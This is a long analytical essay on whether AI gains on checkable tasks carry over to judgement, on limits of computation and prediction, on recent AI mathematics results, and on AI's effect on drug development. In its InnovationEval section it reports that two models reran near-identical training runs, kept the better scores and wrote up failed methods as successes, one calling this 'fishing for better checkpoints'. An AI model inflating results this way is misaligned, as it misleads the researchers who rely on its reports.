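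The same model can do well on checkable problems and still show poor judgement. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model completed some difficult software tasks that every public model METR had tried had failed. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. That was only one task, but one would expect these mistakes from a model that had mostly practised on problems where someone else had already defined success.

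Slow feedback doesn't explain every weakness. In an earlier follow-up, METR found that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, even though it's easy to check whether a program clicked the right button. This was partly because the models' vision was poor. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested whether features of METR's software tasks made models unusually strong or weak for a task's length. Only one feature, whether known approaches were enough to solve the task, was significant, and only barely. With several features tested, chance could easily produce one such result. Every task had an automatic check, so the analysis couldn't compare checkable tasks with judgement tasks.

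### Tasks delegated inside OpenAI

AI companies can see how their models do on real work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company studied the research tasks that its own employees delegate to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
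|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

That is a large improvement in seven months, but better models may not account for all of it. Employees choose which tasks to delegate, and they may have learned which ones agents handle well and how to describe them. They may also give agents harder work as they come to trust them, which would understate the improvement. Heavier spending may have contributed too. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that top researchers spend $23,000 a day on coding agents. The times are estimates of how long a person would need, so errors in them would put some tasks in the wrong row.

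The standard is also strict, because an agent that needed one sentence of correction counts as having needed help. A new employee who never asked a question would probably fail many of these tasks too.

According to EconoTimes, agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Checkability alone does not easily explain this gap, because programmers can test serving code automatically, at least in part, while monitoring a training run calls for some judgement about whether an odd result matters. The coding tasks may have been longer or harder.

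In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses OpenAI's data and similar figures from Google to argue that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. He calculates that, at 80 per cent success, benchmarks imply a horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI observed for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. He attributes the gap to the need for tasks that a program can mark, which leads benchmark designers to pick clear-cut tasks and leave out the mess of ordinary work.

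Naam is probably right about that selection, but his exact ratios are less certain. The benchmark horizon in his comparison is converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured directly by METR. The ratio also depends on the choice of models. It rises from 33 to 133 when he compares the best models of 1 September, whose benchmark horizon is 26.7 hours, with OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes.

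His choice of 80 per cent success matters even more. A curve like METR's, drawn through the two figures for each month in the table, gives these rough horizons:

| Horizon on delegated work | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 50 minutes | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's benchmark trend, while the 80 per cent horizon hardly moved. Two points are very few for a curve, and the lower row depends on extrapolating from tasks of two hours or more to tasks of a few minutes, although the result is close to Naam's 12 minutes. If the pattern is real, agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. People who want to stop checking the work would then notice very little of the rapid progress seen by those who want an occasional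 impressive result.

Part of that unreliability may come from impossible tasks, which benchmark designers remove when they find them. Naam lists such tasks among his critics' objections. If one delegated task in ten can't be done, because the data are missing or the request makes no sense, an agent has to complete 89 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall.

### Rediscovering a training method

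Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether AI can carry out a whole research project, from having an idea to showing that it works. Owen and Bye (2026) describe the first results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. They took a recent paper by human researchers on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They asked two models that had never seen the paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing method. Each model had no internet access and 3,000 hours on a graphics processor, the type of chip used for training.

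Neither came close to matching SDPO. On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement, apparently by copying older methods it knew about. But its technique slowed training, and at similar running times the figure fell to 15 per cent. Fable 5's technique didn't help at all.

Both models nevertheless wrote up their work as if they had succeeded. They had repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the better results. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so this can make a useless method look good. The best of ten runs will on average score about one and a half standard deviations above the true mean. Fable 5 apparently recognised what it was doing, since it described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye are unsure whether to call the models' behaviour cheating or confusion.

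The failure occurred even though a program could score every technique. InnovationEval therefore meets the usual criteria for a checkable task, except speed and cost, but it does not meet Patel's condition. If one proper experiment takes 100 processor-hours, the model gets 30 tries, far too few to find a good idea by trial and error. It has to judge in advance which ideas are worth testing, and decide when to abandon one.

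Models also made mistakes in carrying out ideas and interpreting disappointing experiments, even when they knew the answer in outline. Owen and Bye tried newer models whose training data had probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra did best, by building on a partial version of SDPO without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried SDPO but abandoned it after several bad results. Neither matched the original paper, and Fable 5 didn't either when Owen and Bye gave it the text.

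This is a demanding standard for a first test. SDPO is one paper, and Owen and Bye could choose it because it had worked. Other human researchers with the same budget must have tried ideas that failed, and most never published the results. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same 3,000 hours and the same starting point. Both companies have since released stronger models, and Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast.

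### Two years behind, or a lower ceiling?

Todd argues mainly that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. He thinks AI is only "a couple of years" behind on hard-to-check tasks, and that existing trends would probably make it superhuman at many of them within four more years. His evidence covers a wide range of work.

Conceptual reasoning is the hardest case, since even philosophers disagree about what counts as success. The non-profit Redwood Research built a benchmark for it, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), from more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Experts and models score the same arguments, and the benchmark measures how closely their scores agree. Todd reports steady improvement over three years and, if the trend continues, models would match experts in the first half of 2028. METR (2026) used LMCA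 when it tested Claude Mythos 5.1, and LMCA may well be the philosophy test in METR's November update too. If so, METR's finding that models fall short of people and Todd's finding that they are improving fast come from the same test and don't conflict.

Todd cites a benchmark of research taste in which a model designs experiments to improve some outcome, for example by tuning a small model for a particular job. A model with better taste picks more informative experiments, so it reaches the same result with less computing power. Scores began to rise faster around the start of 2026.

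Todd's example from ordinary professional work is law. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 could not complete any of the tasks in a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey. By November, GPT-6.2 could complete about 16 per cent. Todd adds that spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled during the year. The spending figure is weaker evidence. Firms may buy a product because it is cheap or because they fear falling behind, and they can use it for routine searches that need little judgement.

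These examples refute the idea that AI is improving *only* at mathematics and code. It is harder to say how much they show about judgement, because each benchmark covers only work that somebody has found a way to mark. On LMCA, matching the experts' scores is a proxy for reasoning well, and a model gets no credit for noticing something that all the experts missed. Rating an argument is also easier than thinking of a good one. The research benchmark measures taste through a result that a program can calculate. Naam's complaint about selection therefore applies to Todd's evidence too. Models may be improving least at the tasks that nobody has managed to turn into a benchmark, and charts of benchmark scores would not show this.

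Toby Ord, the philosopher who doubted OpenAI's loss curve, suspects that performance on hard-to-check tasks will level off at a lower plateau. We can't tell from rapid progress today whether he or Todd is right. In the invented example below, a model's score on a judgement task follows an S-shaped curve that either approaches 100, as it would if judgement only lagged behind checkable skills, or flattens out at 40.

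| Year | Score if judgement merely lags | Score if judgement has a lower plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 11.9 | 10.8 |
| 6 | 50.0 | 29.2 |
| 8 | 88.1 | 38.1 |

For four years, the two curves differ by less than a real benchmark's margin of error. A rise from 0 to 16 per cent on legal tasks falls in this early period, so it is good evidence that models are improving fast but almost no evidence of how high scores will eventually go. LMCA should be more informative over the next two years, as models approach the experts' level.

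Ord's view needs a reason for the plateau, and the need for easy repetition could be that reason. If models learn judgement mainly from human writing and a limited number of expert verdicts, they might approach the level of good experts and then improve slowly, because nobody could supply better verdicts for training. In mathematics, by contrast, a proof checker is just as reliable when the proof is beyond any human mathematician. Such a plateau in judgement would still be near expert level, which is high enough to be very useful.

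Todd also suggests that researchers or AI systems might get past any such limit by discovering learning algorithms that need far fewer attempts. He thinks discovering them is probably a checkable task itself and could take as little as a year. InnovationEval is close to a direct test of this, since models have to find a better training technique and the result is scored automatically. The models of mid-2026 mostly failed it. This suggests that a measurable result isn't enough when each experiment is expensive, though it doesn't rule out success next year.

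Todd and Naam disagree less about the current gap between benchmarks and messy work than their titles suggest. If horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months, which is close to Todd's couple of years. They disagree mainly about what happens next. Todd expects performance on messy work to keep rising at roughly the pace of the benchmarks, so the lag would stay about the same length. Naam finds that the ratio between benchmark forecasts and real work is growing, which would mean the lag is getting longer.

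### How much of the improvement is transfer

The debate confuses how good models currently are at judgement tasks, how fast they are improving, and how much of that improvement is transfer from checkable tasks. METR's finding that nobody wanted the AI-designed evaluations is about current ability. Todd's charts and OpenAI's comparison of March with October are about the rate of improvement, and none of this evidence measures transfer.

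Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6.2, OpenAI could have improved its models' legal work by buying more legal data, paying lawyers to mark answers, training harder on code, or all of these. The law scores alone can't show which. The difference matters because if most of the gain came from the lawyers' marking, a field with few experts or slow results will stay behind.

InnovationEval comes closest to separating ability from prior exposure, because the first two models had never seen the paper. But this controls only for knowing the answer. Both models had presumably read thousands of other machine learning papers, and their developers may have trained them on research tasks. The models that had seen the paper were also newer and generally stronger, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of having seen it.

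A company could measure transfer by making four versions of one pretrained model. One would get neither kind of extra training, one would practise only checkable tasks such as mathematics and code, one would get only direct training in law, and one would get both. Lawyers who didn't know which version had written each answer would then mark all four on new cases. The results might look like this invented example:

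| | No direct legal training | Direct legal training |
|---|---|---|
| No practice on checkable tasks | 20 | 40 |
| Practice on checkable tasks | 32 | 50 |

Here practice on checkable tasks adds 12 points to the score of a model with no legal training and 10 points to the score of one that already has it. The practice and legal training together add 30 points, so transfer accounts for between a third and two-fifths of the improvement.

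The lawyers should mark the substance of the advice, and their marks should not be used in training. Otherwise the experiment might mostly measure better presentation, which accounted for some of the apparent transfer in the controlled experiments on smaller models. Including cases that the courts decided after the model's training would help. Like the smaller experiments, this design would measure only what the extra practice adds to pretraining.

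Running the experiment with different amounts of practice on mathematics and code would also test Ord's suspicion. If the legal score kept rising each time the company doubled that practice, progress in fields where results take seconds could help fields such as medicine, where they can take years. If the legal score soon stopped rising while the mathematics score continued to rise, transfer would have a limit, and further gains in legal judgement would have to come from lawyers or a new training method.

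## Problems that are solvable in principle but too costly or unpredictable

Even a model whose skills transferred perfectly to every domain would fail at some problems, because some limits apply to any solver. A few kinds of problem have no general method of solution. Many more have a method that would take longer than the age of the universe to run, and some depend on information that nobody has.

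### No general method

No program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. The same limit applies to some problems that don't seem to involve programs. One is finding whole-number solutions to equations made from whole numbers, unknowns, addition and multiplication, such as y² = x³ − 2. A program that tries every pair of whole numbers will soon find x = 3, y = 5. But if an equation has no solution, the program will run forever, and nobody watching can tell whether a solution is about to appear. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) recounts that mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can determine, for every such equation, whether it has a whole-number solution.

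That doesn't make any particular equation impossible to settle. For example, y² = 3x + 2 has no whole-number solution, because a square number divided by 3 leaves a remainder of 0 or 1, never 2. Mathematicians routinely settle equations this way, using a different argument for each family. A machine could do the same and might settle every equation anyone cared about, though nobody could guarantee this in advance.

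### A method that costs too much

A cryptographic hash turns any text into a fixed-length string of bits. Websites store the hash of a password instead of the password itself, so a thief who steals the list has to work backwards from the hashes to the passwords. The obvious way is to guess a text, calculate its hash and compare. If the hash were only 10 bits long, this would take about 1,000 guesses, and every extra bit doubles the number. Common hashes have 256 bits, which means about 10⁷⁷ guesses. A billion computers that each made a trillion guesses a second would need about 4 × 10⁴⁸ years.

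Faster computers hardly help, since ten more bits cancel out a thousandfold increase in speed. A more intelligent solver would have to find a weakness in the hash that made most of the guesses unnecessary. Nobody has found such a weakness in the best hashes or proved that none exists.

### P versus NP

That gap in knowledge is part of the most famous open question in computer science, P versus NP. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems for which a program can *check* a proposed solution that quickly. The question is whether the two classes are the same, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. It was still open in early December 2026, though most computer scientists expect that the classes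 differ.

*OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), a Chinese science news report, describes a typical problem in NP. Given a row of switches and a list of rules, such as "switch 2 on, or switch 5 off, or switch 9 on", the task is to set the switches so that at least one part of every rule is true. Checking a setting takes one look at each rule. Finding one that works is much harder, because each extra switch doubles the number of possible settings. Ten switches have about 1,000 settings, and a few hundred switches have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Many practical problems in chip design and scheduling can take this form.

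In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that no method for the switch problem can avoid this exponential growth. Many later results about which problems are hard depended on the hypothesis being true. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved it false, as *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reported. OpenAI checked the proof with Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of an argument. According to 许, Impagliazzo called the first version of the proof completely unreadable, then joined the team that rewrote it.

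This does not mean that P equals NP, as Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science*, points out. A method can beat exponential growth and still be much slower than anything in P. The middle column below shows one such rate, chosen for illustration and not taken from OpenAI's proof:

| Switches (n) | n² steps | 2^√n steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | about 1,000 | about 10³⁰ |
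| 400 | 160,000 | about 1 million | about 10¹²⁰ |
| 10,000 | 100 million | about 10³⁰ | about 10³⁰¹⁰ |

The middle method takes fewer steps than the one in P at 100 switches, but far too many to be practical at 10,000. The classes describe how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, so they can be a poor guide to how many steps one problem of a given size takes. A method that took n¹⁰⁰ steps would count as fast, even though it would be too slow to use.

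### Missing information

More computing power doesn't help when the answer depends on something nobody has measured. Suppose someone writes down "yes" or "no", tosses a coin in private and reverses the answer if the coin lands heads. Anyone who sees only the final word learns nothing about the original from it, however clever they are.

In a chaotic system, a tiny uncertainty about the starting state soon becomes a large one. Suppose you take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop anything before the decimal point, and repeat. The eighth result is 0.800 if you start from 0.300, but 0.056 if you start from 0.301. The rule is simple, but anyone who knows the starting number only to two decimal places can't predict the eighth result.

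Weather behaves similarly. Suppose that errors in a forecast double every two days, and that the forecast is useless once it is wrong by 5 degrees. If today's temperatures are known to within 0.01 degrees, the forecast lasts about 18 days. Instruments a thousand times better would extend it to about 38 days, because errors take about ten doublings, or 20 days, to grow a thousandfold. Another thousandfold improvement would add another 20 days. Forecasting the temperature a year ahead would require a starting error of less than 10⁻⁵⁴ degrees. Air doesn't have a temperature that exact, since temperature is an average over moving molecules.

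People can often get what they want without such a forecast. Nobody can tell a year ahead whether it will rain in London on 9 July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January, and a farmer can plan on that. People can also control things they can't predict far ahead. A person can balance a broom on their palm by moving their hand when they see it start to tip. A machine that measured more often and reacted faster could steer systems whose distant future it couldn't calculate.

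### Typical cases and good enough answers

Results about hard problems usually concern the worst case, meaning the hardest example of a given size. Real examples are often much easier. Thieves who steal a list of hashed passwords can usually recover many of them, because people choose passwords like "football1" and thieves try those first. Chip designers routinely solve switch problems with many thousands of switches, because the rules describing a real chip have a lot of structure, and setting one switch often forces hundreds of others. Finding the lowest-energy shape of a chain of molecules is as hard as anything in NP, even in simplified models, yet AlphaFold does well at predicting the shapes of most proteins, which evolved to fold reliably.

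This reply doesn't work for every problem. Cryptographers design hashes to be hard to reverse in nearly every case, and guessing a long random password is infeasible.

An approximate answer is also often enough. A delivery company can manage with a route through 500 addresses that is 2 per cent longer than the shortest possible one. But approximation has limits too, and AI has recently helped to establish some of them. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

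One example is dividing people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite sides. Assigning people at random separates half of the rival pairs on average. The standard method guarantees about 88 per cent of the best possible number. Unless P equals NP, no machine will ever guarantee noticeably more than that for every group in a reasonable time, though it might do much better for most groups.

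### Limits that turned out to be wrong

Some limits on what a solver can do are theorems, but others are only beliefs that nobody has refuted. For example, according to Murtagh's *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers* (2026), people thought for millennia that the multiplication method taught in schools was the fastest, until a 23-year-old student found a faster one in 1960.

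The school method multiplies 12 by 34 using four small multiplications: 1 × 3, 1 × 4, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4. The student, Anatoly Karatsuba, needed only three: 1 × 3 = 3, 2 × 4 = 8 and (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21. Subtracting 3 and 8 from 21 leaves 10. The answer is 3 hundreds, 10 tens and 8 ones, or 408. Saving one multiplication in four isn't much here, but with long numbers the saving repeats at every stage.

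Later multiplication methods use the Fourier transform, which vitalik.eth.limo's *What AI math is like* (2026) illustrates with 1234 × 5678. Multiplying each digit of one number by each digit of the other takes 16 small multiplications. Adding the results by column gives 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32, and carrying turns these into 7,006,652. The Fourier transform instead converts each number's digits into a new list, so that multiplying the two lists position by position and converting back gives the same column totals. For numbers with n digits, this takes roughly n log n steps, which most experts thought was the best possible.

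In October 2026, OpenAI published algorithms that multiply numbers and compute the Fourier transform in fewer than n log n steps. The multiplication algorithm uses known methods to split a large transform into many smaller ones. It then lines up their steps side by side and saves a little work by handling huge batches of identical steps together.

The saving is tiny. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, gives the new running time as n × (log n)^(1 − 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵). Even for a number with 10⁸⁰ digits, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, this saves about one step in 10⁵⁴. The algorithm's overheads would add far more steps than that. Vitalik.eth.limo calls results like this "galactic" because they would be useful only at sizes nobody will ever meet, and finds that most of the recent AI algorithms are galactic.

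The discovery still mattered because it showed that the supposed limit was false and that the real one was worth looking for. On 24 November, OpenAI published the real limit for the Fourier transform. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the minimum in the standard theoretical model is about n times the square root of log n. For a million samples, this is about 4.5 times lower than n log n, before overheads.

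The same release also included a reported AI result in the other direction, that a problem is harder than researchers had hoped. They had long conjectured that multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers could take little more than n² steps. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports a proof that the true exponent is 9/4. With n = 1,000, that is about 5.6 million steps instead of 1 million, again ignoring overheads.

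Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects uses to follow once people understand the ideas behind them. Cryptography could be the first exception. Vitalik.eth.limo mentions a rumoured attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects a lot of internet traffic. The number of steps it needs would be about the cube root of the number of possible keys, while the best published attacks need about the square root. With 2²⁵⁶ keys, that is about seven trillion times fewer steps, which would make some codes breakable at very great expense. This is only a rumour, but it illustrates how much a mistaken belief about how much computation a problem takes can matter at the key sizes people use.

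### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula estimates how many primes there are below any number x. The hypothesis implies that this estimate is never wrong by much more than the square root of x. In October, OpenAI's model proved a weaker limit of roughly x^(7/8). When x is 10¹⁶, the weaker limit allows an error of about 100 trillion, compared with about 100 million under the hypothesis.

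On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises his account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. So this was joint work, unlike most of OpenAI's results.

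The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that every step is valid (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Nobody yet understands the proof as a whole. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt to put it into ordinary prose passed 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

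The proof also shows why a problem can be solvable even when one method of solving it would take an impossible amount of computation. In principle, a program could have proved the hypothesis by generating every possible text in order of length and running each one through Lean. If the lines average 30 characters and each character has 100 possible values, there are about 10^1,000,000,000 texts as long as Alpöge's proof. Checking them all would take vastly more computation than breaking a hash. Alpöge and Claude didn't have to, because they used what mathematicians already knew to rule out almost all of them. The amount of computation blind search would need is therefore a very poor predictor of when somebody will solve a problem.

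Expert forecasts were not much better. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave only a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

### Reach across mathematics

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December 2026. An older AI Impacts survey, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, gives a sense of the normal pace. It estimated that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, at which rate 100 of them would produce about one solution every year and a half. The comparison is rough because the survey took its conjectures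 from Wikipedia and warns of various biases.

OpenAI's October release is the best evidence about transfer because one general model produced the results, rather than a specialized model for each subfield. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues estimate the cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result.

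The model attempted about 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372 of them, in most broad areas of mathematics. It fully solved 63 per cent of the 372, or about 6 per cent of all the problems it tried. A mathematician who solved 6 per cent of the open problems in one subfield would be famous, and no person could do that in dozens of subfields. But the model failed to solve more than 90 per cent of the problems, at least with a few hours' effort.

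It is harder to say how new the ideas were. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), written in August, divided AI's successes into counterexamples and known techniques applied where experts had not tried them. That description is now partly out of date, since only 21 per cent of the October results were counterexamples, but many of the results still fit the second category. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer was stunned to find a favourite trick of his in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Moshkovitz, however, found that the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture depended on a bizarre construction unlike anything she knew.

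Sauer's example is hard to explain on a strict version of the assembly view, because nobody could have built practice problems for every pair of techniques in mathematics. Some ability to notice that an old method fits a new problem must have transferred between subfields, and it worked on problems whose answers were not in any training data.

But all this happened in a domain where a computer can check the result. Number theory and geometry use different concepts, but in both a proof is a chain of steps from stated assumptions. OpenAI could train a model to find such chains in any subfield, using Lean or a similar program to check them, so for this kind of training the subfields may be quite similar. Williams raises the possibility that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The October results don't rule that out, because none of them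 involved a comparable task.

Mathematics is also unusual because a solver needs no new measurements. Everything required to prove the Riemann hypothesis was already implied by the axioms when it was posed in 1859, so enough thought could find a proof, but thought alone couldn't determine an untested drug's effects on patients.

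## How much faster AI could make progress in health

Testing a drug in patients takes years, so faster thinking brings treatments sooner only if a lack of thinking is delaying them. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much greater intelligence would speed up a task. For example, greater intelligence would do little to speed up an experiment that has to wait for cells to grow.

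### Amodei's forecast

Amodei lists five things that can limit what intelligence achieves:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments can't start until an earlier one has finished.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
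- People impose constraints, such as the legal requirements for clinical trials, and are slow to change their habits.
- The laws of physics are absolute.

He expects intelligence to find ways around most of these limits eventually. For example, a clever biologist might invent a test on cells that replaces a slow test on animals.

Many biologists reply that AI can analyse data but can't produce more of it. Amodei answers that he is imagining a "virtual biologist", which would design experiments, direct laboratory robots or human assistants, and invent new ways to measure things. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and that together these discoveries drive more than half of progress in biology. He thinks they depend mainly on ingenuity, because the same few people often make them, on small budgets and years after they became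 possible. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

That history is weaker evidence than it looks. CRISPR is an obvious opportunity in hindsight, but biologists in the 1980s knew thousands of other curious facts about bacteria that never proved useful. People who make several discoveries may also have better equipment and colleagues.

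From this, Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, which would give the world "the next 50-100 years of biological progress in 5-10 years". He expects this progress to eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's disease and perhaps double the human lifespan. He is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments.

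He considers a fall of 95 per cent or more in cancer death rates possible, which is more than a compressed century of progress at the current rate would bring. He notes that these death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year. At that rate they would fall by 64 per cent in 50 years and 87 per cent in 100, and a fall of 95 per cent or more would take at least 148 years.

Nobody can yet say whether the forecast as a whole is right, because the period it covers begins only when "powerful AI" exists. Amodei defines this as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for weeks and can run as millions of copies. He wrote that it might arrive as early as 2026, and he repeated the definition in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The best current models meet parts of the definition. They can prove theorems that nobody had proved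 before and work alone for days, but they don't yet seem to match the best biologists at planning experiments. The reasoning behind the forecast, however, can already be compared with what has happened in laboratories and trials.

### The case that other things set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think AI's effects will be large but slow. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a more capable model benefits society only after a long series of steps. Someone has to turn the model into a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Most of these steps depend on things outside the AI system, so improving the system doesn't remove the delays. Narayanan and Kapoor were still making this argument in May 2026, by which time models had become far stronger.

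They also find that AI tends to speed up the parts of a job that weren't slowing it down. Earlier technology has already made those parts efficient, while the bottlenecks persist because of regulation or other outside constraints. In research, competition can also cancel out the gains. If every laboratory writes grant applications twice as fast, each may write twice as many and compete for the same total funding. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor question the common view that AI will speed up science.

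Narayanan also argues in a set of slides that AI can no longer improve much by learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. In medicine, that means treating cells, animals and patients.

Even a huge amount of existing data may not be a substitute. An article in the Timmerman Report, a biotechnology newsletter, points out that biologists have plenty of proxy data but few measurements of the outcomes that matter. Labels such as "works" or "binds" also hold only under particular conditions. A model trained on a billion records of molecules killing cancer cells in dishes might still be poor at predicting which of those molecules will help a patient.

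There is some evidence that hospitals are slow to adopt AI. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, Topol (2026) considers reading medical images to be AI's most significant contribution to medicine so far, and randomised trials support this use. Yet Narayanan cites radiology as a failed forecast, because AI did not replace radiologists as some had predicted. In a survey by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024, though it may well have grown since. Stanford Medicine (2025) warns that an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, could work perfectly in one hospital and fail in another with different staffing.

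This evidence is stronger for AI tools that doctors use than for drugs that AI helps to invent. A hospital doesn't have to reorganise itself to prescribe a drug that AI helped to design. Amodei similarly says that new medicines usually reach patients once companies have developed them. So the dispute over drugs is mostly about what happens before approval.

### The bottleneck arithmetic

Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies a formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, to science. If a fraction f of the work becomes S times faster and the rest stays the same, then

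speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Suppose that developing a drug takes ten years, of which thinking takes four and experiments, recruitment and waiting take six. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, those four years shrink to about two weeks. The programme still takes slightly over six years, so it is only 1.66 times as fast. The table shows how long a ten-year programme would take with other shares of thinking:

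| Share of the time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2 years | 8.02 years | 8 years |
| 40% | 6.4 years | 6.04 years | 6 years |
| 90% | 1.9 years | 1.09 years | 1 year |

Once thinking is ten times faster, speeding it up further saves little time unless thinking originally took up most of the programme. For faster thinking alone to cut a ten-year programme to one year, thinking would have to account for at least 90 per cent of the original time.

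But Amodei's forecast is about total progress, which can grow without any single programme getting much faster. Running ten times as many programmes at once would produce ten times as many results, but it would also require roughly ten times as many laboratories and patients. And if each programme takes six years, even one that starts on the day powerful AI arrives will produce nothing for patients until more than halfway through a ten-year forecast. Amodei avoids this problem by assuming that a very good drug could get through the whole process in about a year.

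The formula also depends on the shares staying fixed, and Duraisamy acknowledges that they may not. It treats the six years of experiments as necessary, but a cleverer researcher might not need all of them.

### Fewer failures

Most of the experimental work in drug development goes into drugs that fail. Only about 10 per cent of drugs that enter clinical trials succeed, according to Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), so companies test an average of ten drugs in trials for each one that works. If better choices about which drugs to test raised the success rate to 30 per cent, they would need to test only about three.

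This could matter more than the speed of thinking. Suppose researchers try one drug at a time for some disease, and each attempt takes ten years:

| Change | Years per attempt | Success rate | Average wait for a working drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10% | 100 years |
| Thinking 100 times faster | 6.04 | 10% | 60 years |
| Better choices | 10 | 30% | 33 years |
| Both | 6.04 | 30% | 20 years |

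Real companies test several drugs at once, so the waits are shorter, but the proportions are similar. With both changes, progress is five times as fast. For progress to be ten times as fast at the same success rate, each attempt would have to take three years, which means halving the time spent on experiments and trials.

There seems to be room to choose better drug targets, the molecules in the body that drugs act on. Rinesi quotes a study of 356,403 clinical trials over four decades, which found that more than 96 per cent focused on previously tested targets. A machine that could assess untested targets well might find many good ones. But companies may prefer familiar targets because failure is so expensive, and models have little data on unfamiliar ones.

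### Why good drugs still need long trials

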